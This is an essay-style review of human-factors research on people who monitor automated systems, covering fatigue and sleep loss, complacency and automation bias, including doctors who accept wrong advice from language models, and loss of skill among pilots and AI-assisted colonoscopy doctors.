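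A week may have been too short to show the full decline. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared sleep limits of five and six and a half hours a night. Lapses in attention increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase stayed about the same in the six-and-a-half-hour group but rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level in the five-hour group. This favours the view that the harm accumulates, at least at five hours or less.

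In *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) gave people five nights of four hours in bed, then one recovery night of up to ten. Full recovery seemed to need more than that. Most volunteers in these experiments were healthy and slept at night, so applying the numbers to people who sleep by day takes some guesswork.

### Do tired people know they are tired?

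Many employers rely on workers to report when they are too tired to work. In the 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people's ratings of their own sleepiness rose after the first short nights and then increased only slightly, while their lapses kept increasing. The ratings didn't reliably distinguish people who had six hours in bed from those who had four. After two weeks, participants were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined, perhaps because each day felt much like the one before.

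People's ratings of their own alertness still have some value. In the experiment with 43-hour days, participants on short sleep rated their alertness at 83 at their best times and 29 at their worst, so they clearly noticed the effects of the clock and of long hours awake. Over three weeks, their average rating dropped from 81 to 53 as their average reaction time quadrupled. In the better-rested group, reaction time nearly doubled while the rating barely moved, from 65 to 63. An operator can probably tell that she is sleepier at four in the morning than at midnight, but she is less likely to notice that she is performing worse this month than last.

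### Comparison with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effects of tiredness and alcohol and found that moderate fatigue impaired people more than an illegal level of alcohol. A later Australian experiment tested 39 transport workers and soldiers during 28 hours without sleep, and again after measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did as badly or worse on some tests as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. On some tests they responded up to 50 per cent more slowly. Later in the night, their performance fell to the level seen at 0.1 per cent.

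The participants had been awake for 17 to 19 hours between about 10:30 p.m. and 1 a.m., before the low point of the body clock. The night operator, awake since noon, would reach the same total between 5 and 7 a.m., so the comparison with drunkenness may understate her impairment. The comparison applies only to speed and accuracy on particular tests, and a tired person may not resemble a drunk one in other ways.

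### Which kind of performance fails first?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who went without sleep for up to 48 hours. Lim and Dinges measured each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of −0.76 means average performance fell by about three-quarters of the usual spread in scores.

| Ability | Measure | Effect of sleep loss |
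|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.76 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.38 |
| Processing speed | Accuracy | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 (not significant) |

Sleep loss impaired simple watching most and reasoning least. The reasoning tests were mostly logic puzzles and similar exercises, in which the rules are given and stay the same, so they don't show whether a tired operator who misses a valve reading will think about it as well as ever once an alarm has roused her. Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making because the measures varied too much to combine.

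Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, reviewed those studies and found a split that resembles Rasmussen's distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based performance. Tired people did well on complex tasks with fixed rules, apparently because the tasks interested them and they made an extra effort. They did badly when they had to deal with the unexpected, revise a plan or come up with something new.

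In one of Harrison and Horne's experiments, people played a realistic marketing game that became steadily harder. After 36 hours awake, players kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier, and went bankrupt or nearly so. Rested players did well. The tired players had no trouble with a separate test of critical reasoning about long, complicated texts, so they could still understand information but couldn't use it to change their decisions. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, found the same weakness with a simpler task. After two nights without sleep, people were worse at using feedback to update what they had learned when the correct responses changed.

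A task's difficulty alone does not seem to determine how much sleep loss impairs it. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* tested the same people on many abilities and confirmed that sustained attention suffered more than working memory. Making the memory task harder did not change how much sleep loss affected it. That task required people to track recent items but never to abandon a plan, so this result is compatible with Harrison and Horne's.

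For the night operator, routine monitoring probably fails first. Rule-based performance holds up best, so she can probably still work through a familiar procedure. Knowledge-based performance is also vulnerable, though nobody has measured it on the same scale as lapses. If she starts the spare pump and nothing improves, she may well keep following the procedure after it has stopped making sense, the rule-based mistake Reason described. At that point, a second person who has slept could help her more than a louder alarm.

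### Air traffic control in 2025 and 2026

American air traffic controllers direct aircraft, so they are not purely monitors, but they too have to notice rare dangers on long night shifts. They are also short-staffed. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*, they worked 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, and many have to work six-day weeks. Overtime averaged 167 hours each, about four times as much as in 2013, but that equals only 21 extra eight-hour shifts a year. Someone who works a sixth day nearly every week does about 400 hours of overtime, so the burden must be very uneven.

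In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reduced its staffing target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563. It had about 11,000, so the shortfall against the target shrank from roughly 3,600 to 1,600 without any hiring. The FAA (2026) argues that better scheduling will reduce overtime and the fatigue it can cause. Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan* reports that local managers still draw up the schedules by hand, so there is room for improvement.

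The agency also wants controllers to spend more than five hours of each eight-hour shift handling traffic, up from about four. This could give them more days off to recover, but it would leave less time for breaks during the shift. Whether controllers are less tired depends on whether the agency actually cuts the sixth workdays. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* that more than 400 self-identified controllers warned in September that the system was at a breaking point.

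Overtime figures show how much time controllers have for sleep, but they don't measure how much controllers sleep or how well they perform. Short staffing can also cause problems without making anyone tired. Just before midnight on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire engine while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing both pilots. Skores and Muntean (2026), in *‘Playing with fire’*, reported that the two controllers on duty were covering several positions between them when delays had made traffic unusually heavy. Safety investigators had worried for years about combining positions on late shifts. But the early evidence pointed to workload as a possible problem, and nobody had shown that either controller was short of sleep.

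### What duty limits and fatigue models can predict

A duty-time limit caps the hours a person may work or sets a minimum break between shifts. It rules out the most dangerous schedules and is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure that people get enough sleep in their time off. Suppose a plant requires ten hours between shifts. An operator who lives nearby can sleep for eight of them, while one with an hour's commute and a baby may manage five. Ten hours off also allow less sleep during the day than at night, because the body clock makes daytime sleep harder.

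*Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024) describes fatigue models that estimate a person's alertness from her sleep and the daily rhythm of her body clock. They treat sleep as a reservoir that drains while she is awake and refills while she sleeps. Some also include "microlapses", tiny gaps in mental processing that build up during a task. One such model closely matched an experiment in which slow responses rose from 1 per cent early in the task to over 5 per cent at the end. A manager can use a fatigue model to compare two rosters by which is likely to leave more people tired at four in the morning.

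Predicting how a particular operator will perform is much harder. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, kept the same people awake for 36 hours on separate occasions. Some had hardly any extra lapses and others had many, and each person followed nearly the same pattern every time. Van Dongen and Dinges report that these stable differences between people accounted for 67.5 per cent of the variation in the results. Sleeping six hours a night for the week beforehand had much less effect than these individual differences.

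The limit of 15.84 waking hours is also an average. Soon reports that it varied between people with a standard deviation of 3.58 hours. Someone one standard deviation above the average could stay awake for 18 hours a day without exceeding their limit. On the same schedule, someone one standard deviation below the average would build up about 80 excess hours in two weeks, more than two and a half times the figure for an average person.

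Employers can't easily identify in advance who is vulnerable to sleep loss. Performance when rested explained less than a quarter of the differences between people when they were sleep-deprived. Testing people while they are tired would be more informative, because each person's results are repeatable. But people who resisted sleep loss on the vigilance test did not always resist it on tests of other abilities, so an operator who stays alert all night may still be poor at working out why a valve is open.

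## Complacency and automation bias

A rested operator who likes her job may still fail to check the cooling system's screen. She has a log to write and a delivery to arrange, and the cooling system has worked every night for years. This may be complacency or a sensible use of her time, and psychologists disagree about how to tell the two apart. Even when she checks the screen, automation bias may lead her to accept the computer's mistaken explanation of what she sees.

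### The 1993 experiment

By 1976, the manual that American aviation safety staff used to code incident reports defined complacency, but researchers took much longer to produce the effect in an experiment. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an early attempt by Thackray and Touchstone. People did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some with a computer aid that advised them on how to prevent collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. Growing complacency should have made people slower to respond to the late failure, but they were faster.

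Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a busier task. They reasoned that Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only one thing to watch, whereas pilots who reported complacency usually had several tasks to do at once.

Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The computer did a third task, watching four engine gauges and resetting any that showed an abnormal value. Sometimes it failed to reset a gauge, and the participant then had to notice the abnormal value and reset the gauge by hand.

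The computer corrected a constant proportion of the malfunctions for some people, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability.

In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This is hard to explain by boredom or exhaustion, because watching four gauges is duller than watching them while flying the aircraft, so boredom should have made people miss more failures. People could evidently see the failures, but they seem to have looked elsewhere when they were busy with other tasks.

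It is more puzzling that people monitored the computer worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied. According to Prinzel, the constant-reliability groups did about equally badly, although the less reliable computer missed nearly half of the malfunctions and so gave people good reason to check. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. Prinzel links this to the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who accept a first impression without thinking about it seldom reconsider it. A machine whose reliability keeps changing would give them a reason to reconsider.

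Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the experiment in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen. People using automation with constant, high reliability still missed failures, so the position of the gauges did not explain the misses.

A 2004 replication by Bagheri and Jamieson had a different result. Only people whose automation had constant high reliability did badly, while those whose automation had constant low reliability detected a larger share of the failures. This suggests that people neglect a machine because it seldom fails, which is easier to understand than neglecting it because it fails at a steady rate. But the replication tested only 24 people in four groups, or about six per group, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

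### Very reliable machines and first failures

A computer that corrects 87.5 per cent of malfunctions is not very reliable by the standards of a cockpit or a chemical plant. In the replication, 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and even the better computer failed to correct two of them. If it had corrected 99.9 per cent, a person would have waited more than ten hours on average for a failure.

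Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies closer to real conditions. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring highly reliable systems, and the researchers examined the effects of reliability, monitoring complexity, trust, and experience with the system. Studies of this kind are difficult because researchers can't calculate a detection rate for a person who encounters only one failure.

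More frequent failures make measurement easier, but they also change how people behave. Thackray and Touchstone's participants may have responded faster to the second failure because the first had warned them. Prinzel cites studies by Muir, Lee and Moray in which trust fell after a malfunction and recovered as long as nothing else went wrong. An experiment with many failures may therefore make people look like better monitors than they would be in a plant that goes years without one. In such a plant, the first failure matters most, and it happens when the operator's trust is highest.

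Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice can't overcome it. When operators practise with a reliable machine, most of their checks find nothing wrong.

Complacency need not involve a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model built from simple linked units, like a neural network. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying reliability, harder tasks, and periodically returning control to the operator. Complacency may therefore be a by-product of ordinary learning. But these results were already known, and reproducing them is an easier test than predicting new ones.

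### Did she look often enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To call her complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should have looked. Moray later used "complacent" for people who look too seldom, "sceptical" for people who look too often, and "eutectic" for people who look as often as they should.

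The objection also concerns blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a designer gives an operator more screens than she can watch, the operator will neglect some of them, however diligent she is.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*. In the replication, they had recorded where people looked 30 times a second. They then worked out where people should have looked, in three steps:

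1. For each task, they defined a cost between 0 for perfect performance and 1 for total failure. For the gauges, this was the share of automation failures that a person missed.
2. They had people look at one part of the screen at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how the cost fell as people looked more often.
3. They assumed that each look takes a second, and calculated the division of looks that made the total cost of the three tasks as small as possible.

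The best strategy was to look at the aircraft every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could quite manage this, because they also had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard, but the researchers could use it as a benchmark.

People with constant, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than this and than the other groups did, which looks like complacency on Moray's definition. But they neglected the gauges most in the first half-hour and then improved. By the eighth of the twelve ten-minute blocks, they were monitoring about as efficiently as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable machine.

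Their detection rate stayed low even after they began looking at the gauges more often. A researcher who had recorded only missed failures would not have noticed that they were looking more. They may have been looking at the gauges without taking them in.

The model's standard is open to challenge too. The best interval between looks at the gauges was almost the same for both levels of reliability, though a machine that fails less often would seem to need less watching. This is because the model's penalty for missing every failure is 1, whether there were seven failures in ten minutes or only two. At one look every 4.3 seconds, a person looks about 140 times in ten minutes, which is about 20 looks per failure with the less reliable computer and about 70 with the more reliable one.

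Bagheri and Jamieson measured the harm from missed failures this way because they had told people that the three tasks were equally important. At a chemical plant, however, two accidents do less harm than seven. If every missed failure does the same harm, checking the more reliable machine is worth only two-sevenths as much as checking the less reliable one, and some of what the model counts as neglect may be sensible.

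### When is a check worth making?

Comparing the effort of a check with the harm it could prevent may explain an operator's inattention, and it also gives a rule for when she should check. A check is worth making when p × L is greater than k, where p is the chance that the machine has failed since the last check, L is the harm that catching the failure would prevent, and k is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L.

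Suppose the night operator needs two minutes to read the cooling screen properly, and the plant values that time at $2. The valve takes an hour to open fully, so an hourly check would catch a failing pump in time. If the chance that the pump has begun to fail in the past hour is 1 in 100,000, and an overheated tank would cost $1 million, each check saves $10 on average for $2 of her time, so she should make it.

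The plant then buys a pump that fails a tenth as often. Each hourly check now saves only $1 and still costs $2, so she should spend the time on something else. One night the new pump fails, and the tank overheats. An investigator finds that she had not opened the cooling screen all night and calls her complacent. But given what she and the plant knew, she was right not to check, because skipping the checks saved money overall, even allowing for occasional accidents like this one.

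The term k includes any harm to her other work while she checks. This helps explain the second experiment in 1993. People with nothing else to do could look at the gauges constantly and lose almost nothing, but when they also had to steer an aircraft, each look took a second away from steering. The formula doesn't explain as well why people neglected a computer that failed nearly half the time, unless, as the replication suggests, they neglected it less than Parasuraman and colleagues thought.

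An accident report that mentions complacency should therefore give p, L and k. The case that the operator in the Tempe crash was complacent is strong, because L was a person's life and k, the effort of glancing at the road, was almost zero.

### Wrong estimates and other people's losses

An operator can apply the rule correctly and still check too little if her estimate of p is wrong. She has to estimate it largely from experience, and she can learn very little about p from a machine that rarely fails. Suppose she has worked at the plant for 10,000 hours without seeing the pump fail. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 hours, she had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it is ten times more reliable, the chance was about 99 per cent. She can hardly tell from her own experience whether the pump needs an hourly check.

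An aid's failure rate may also change without the operator noticing. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 analysis, used data from 60 people who worked with an aid that was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 per cent without any announcement. People were more likely to report a problem when the fall was larger and when they had longer to notice it. They were less likely to report a small fall if the aid had started at 90 per cent. They completed only 100 trials, and a similar decline in a much more reliable machine would take far longer to detect.

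People may also treat a lucky escape as proof of safety. Aerossurance describes a team of track workers near Doncaster, England, who walked back from their work site in May 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened. They did the same after lunch and had a near miss, and all of them agreed that complacency had played a part. Although they were not monitoring a machine, an operator who skips a check and finds the plant running normally in the morning likewise learns, wrongly, that skipping it was safe.

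Even if her estimate of p is exact, she may check too rarely or too often when her own loss from an accident differs from the plant's. Suppose she has the older pump, so a check saves $10, but she would bear only a twentieth of the loss from an accident, perhaps through a missed bonus. The check is then worth 50 cents to her and costs her $2 of effort, so she has a reason to skip it even though the plant would benefit. Her employer could threaten to dismiss her after any accident, but if that makes her fear the loss too much, she will check constantly and neglect her other work, which Moray would call sceptical monitoring.

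Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant quoted by Aerossurance, makes a similar distinction. Instead of using the word "complacency", she would ask whether a person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to tolerate it. Better information about failures helps an operator who underestimates p, but not one who knows p and skips the check because somebody else would bear the loss.

Innes-Jones's distinction is useful because investigators use the broader word so freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified the factors in track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common, appearing in 75 per cent of them. Aerossurance suggests that it may have been a convenient label. The same factor may also be present on most days without an accident, in which case it does little to explain why accidents happen.

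In research that Prinzel cites, people's decisions to use automation depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in doing the work themselves. Prinzel's own study found that people's confidence in their ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency, but also limited how they used automation to manage their workload and increased other hazardous states of mind. An employer who chose only confident operators might therefore reduce complacency but make these other problems worse.

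### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine has not prompted her. In an error of commission, she acts on the machine's wrong advice. The night operator makes an error of omission if she ignores the drifting valve because no alarm has sounded. She makes an error of commission if the computer wrongly reports that the reaction is running hot and she follows its recommendation to cut the flow of chemicals. The captain near Cali made an error of commission when he accepted the wrong waypoint.

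A crash at Detroit in August 1987 shows how hard it can be to identify an error of omission afterwards. The crew of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 tried to take off without having extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft rolled from side to side, hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. According to Prinzel, the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to extend the flaps, and the take-off warning system was not working.

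Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. The crew may have taken the silence of the warning system to mean that the aircraft was ready. But they may simply have forgotten the checklist, as pilots could have done before such warnings existed. In that case, the lack of a warning left their error uncorrected but did not cause it. Investigators can establish that no alarm sounded much more easily than they can establish that the crew were relying on one.

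Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are different forms of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had treated automation bias as a flaw in judgement, like other mental shortcuts, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's view it also depends on how people divide their attention. An operator who accepts the computer's diagnosis may never have given the valve reading enough attention to judge between the two.

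This would help explain why expertise protects people so little. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts and beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. An expert's knowledge of pumps can't help her if she doesn't attend to the evidence about this one. A second operator may not help either if both rely on the same computer.

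The account is less convincing when a person studies the evidence carefully and still prefers the machine's answer. She has paid attention, so her error is in how much weight she gives each source. Telling her to look again would do little good, though it might be enough for someone who had not looked.

Following a machine's advice is not in itself a bias, even when the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 85 cases in 100 correctly and an AI system diagnoses 95. If she always accepts its answer, she makes five errors of commission, but she would have made 15 errors alone. She would do better if she could recognise the five cases the system gets wrong. But if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, when she can't tell which of them is right, she may lose much of the benefit.

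### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Language models make this problem harder because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of the effect on doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The trial ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. The registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists the model as ChatGPT-4o.

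All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. Doctors who received recommendations with errors made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who received error-free ones, so their medical education and AI training did not fully protect them from the effect of the errors.

The trial doesn't show that AI training is useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done worse. It also doesn't show that doctors would be better off without the model, because it didn't compare the harm from the model's wrong answers with the benefit of its right ones, with errors about as common as they are in practice.

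Medical expertise seems to give some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors were more resilient to the AI's errors than laypeople. The order in which people received information mattered almost as much as whether they were doctors. People who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians, and doctors deferred particularly strongly when the model's explanations came first.

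This result fits the attentional account, because a doctor who starts with a diagnosis may look mainly for signs that support it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people adjust too little from the first answer they hear. Either way, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will catch the AI's mistakes just because they could have made the right diagnosis alone.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describe the ideal as "trust calibration", in which doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. In a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in AI, they tested a behavioural nudge, a small prompt meant to bring doctors closer to that ideal. Each doctor assessed six written cases.

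With so few cases, even one wrong recommendation is an error rate of about 17 per cent. A doctor who notices an error that early has good reason to examine the other answers closely. In a clinic where the model is wrong once in 200 cases, she could work for weeks before encountering an error, and by then she might have stopped checking the model's answers. But a real patient gives her a stronger reason to check than a written case does. Trials of this kind could therefore understate or overstate how often doctors accept wrong advice at work.

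## Lost practice and the difficulty of taking over

An operator who notices a failure and isn't misled by the computer's mistaken explanation still has to run the plant herself, which she may not have done for years. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people unfit for the job it leaves them. The paper has little data of its own, but researchers have since tested several steps of its argument.

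### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how far to move a control and when. Someone who used to run the plant well, but has since only watched it, may therefore be a beginner again. Suppose the night operator has to bring the tank down from 80 degrees to 70 by hand. A practised operator makes a few well-judged valve movements and the temperature settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings either side of 70. These swings also make diagnosis harder, because the inexperienced operator can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the valve.

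Knowledge fades too. An operator needs her mental model to invent a response to an unusual fault, and people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge compares unused knowledge to a school subject that you passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. People also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so a classroom course can't replace experience. In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Some observers already worried that the plants were relying on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire.

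Even an operator with perfect skill and knowledge would not know what the plant was doing when she took over. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps a running set of predictions and decisions in her head, such as "the reaction will peak in ten minutes, so I'll open the valve a little before then". This takes time to build up, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act before she has that feel.

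The computer hands over control when something is wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. But she is out of practice and has the extra work of correcting her own mistakes. Written procedures can't cover every fault, so her employer expects her to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice in their ordinary work.

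Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because an operator can lack either the skill to control the plant or knowledge of its current state without lacking the other. For example, an operator who practises working a valve every week may still not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour.

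### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Manual skill seems to last better than Bainbridge expected. In an experiment reported in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well if they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at the thinking that goes with flying, such as recalling procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was.

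Airline pilots are in a different position, because they fly all the time while computers do much of the work. Researchers led by NASA tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in an experiment published in 2014. These pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that works out the control movements for the pilot to follow.)

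Despite this, they flew well by hand. On the approach to landing, without either system, they met every altitude target and 45 of 48 speed targets. Two of the 16 strayed from the glide path but noticed quickly and broke off the landing. They had more trouble in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The researchers then took away the computer that normally handles navigation. All but one of the pilots could still tune in a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the old equipment. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without any such error.

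Instrument failures caused the most trouble. The researchers had secretly disabled the system that announces such failures, and in nearly every case the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer pilots tried to find out what. When one altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until they set off the stall warning, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

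Practised movement, which is skill-based, held up much better than planning and diagnosis. This fits the 1971 result, but the simulator experiment can't establish on its own that automation caused the errors, because nobody had tested these pilots before they started using navigation computers and there was no comparison group from older aircraft. Diagnosis may be harder than steering. With all the airspeed readings wrong, even a well-practised pilot would have had little reliable information for a diagnosis.

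The researchers also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). The researchers suggested that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they follow the computer's work closely. That is plausible, but pilots who are weaker at navigation may simply find navigation less interesting to follow. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. If so, the practice gave them rules for those failures but did little to improve their reasoning about new ones.

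### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Studies of doctors provide a more direct test, because researchers can measure the same people's work before and after automation arrives. In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

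*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

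Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, which would have helped to check whether doctors were less careful. In Science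 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had already got worse. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, that would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

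It is also doubtful that the doctors lost a skill. They had practised medicine for an average of 27.6 years, and they kept doing examinations without AI throughout. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out ordinary drift over time, but it is an equally good reason to doubt rapid forgetting. A change of habit is more likely. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and doctors might keep doing this when the AI is off.

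In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the decline may reflect "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the decline may have been mostly in less serious growths. In a published reply, the Polish team described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

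*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
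| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse after it was gone. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, so a moderate loss is still possible. The AI had made no clear difference to them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

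The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might be real but temporary. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, where a change would be easiest to miss.

Longer use of AI doesn't seem to have caused a decline at one Japanese hospital. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched examinations over three years, half of them in rooms with AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes this result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Ordinary learning over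 the three years could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

A later letter on the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. But doctors using AI would have to miss more than half of the cancers to produce such a gap, so a difference between the two groups of patients seems more likely.

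Patients may still benefit while the AI is working. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. The study didn't test how well doctors who had used the AI performed without it.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish one.

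### Situation awareness

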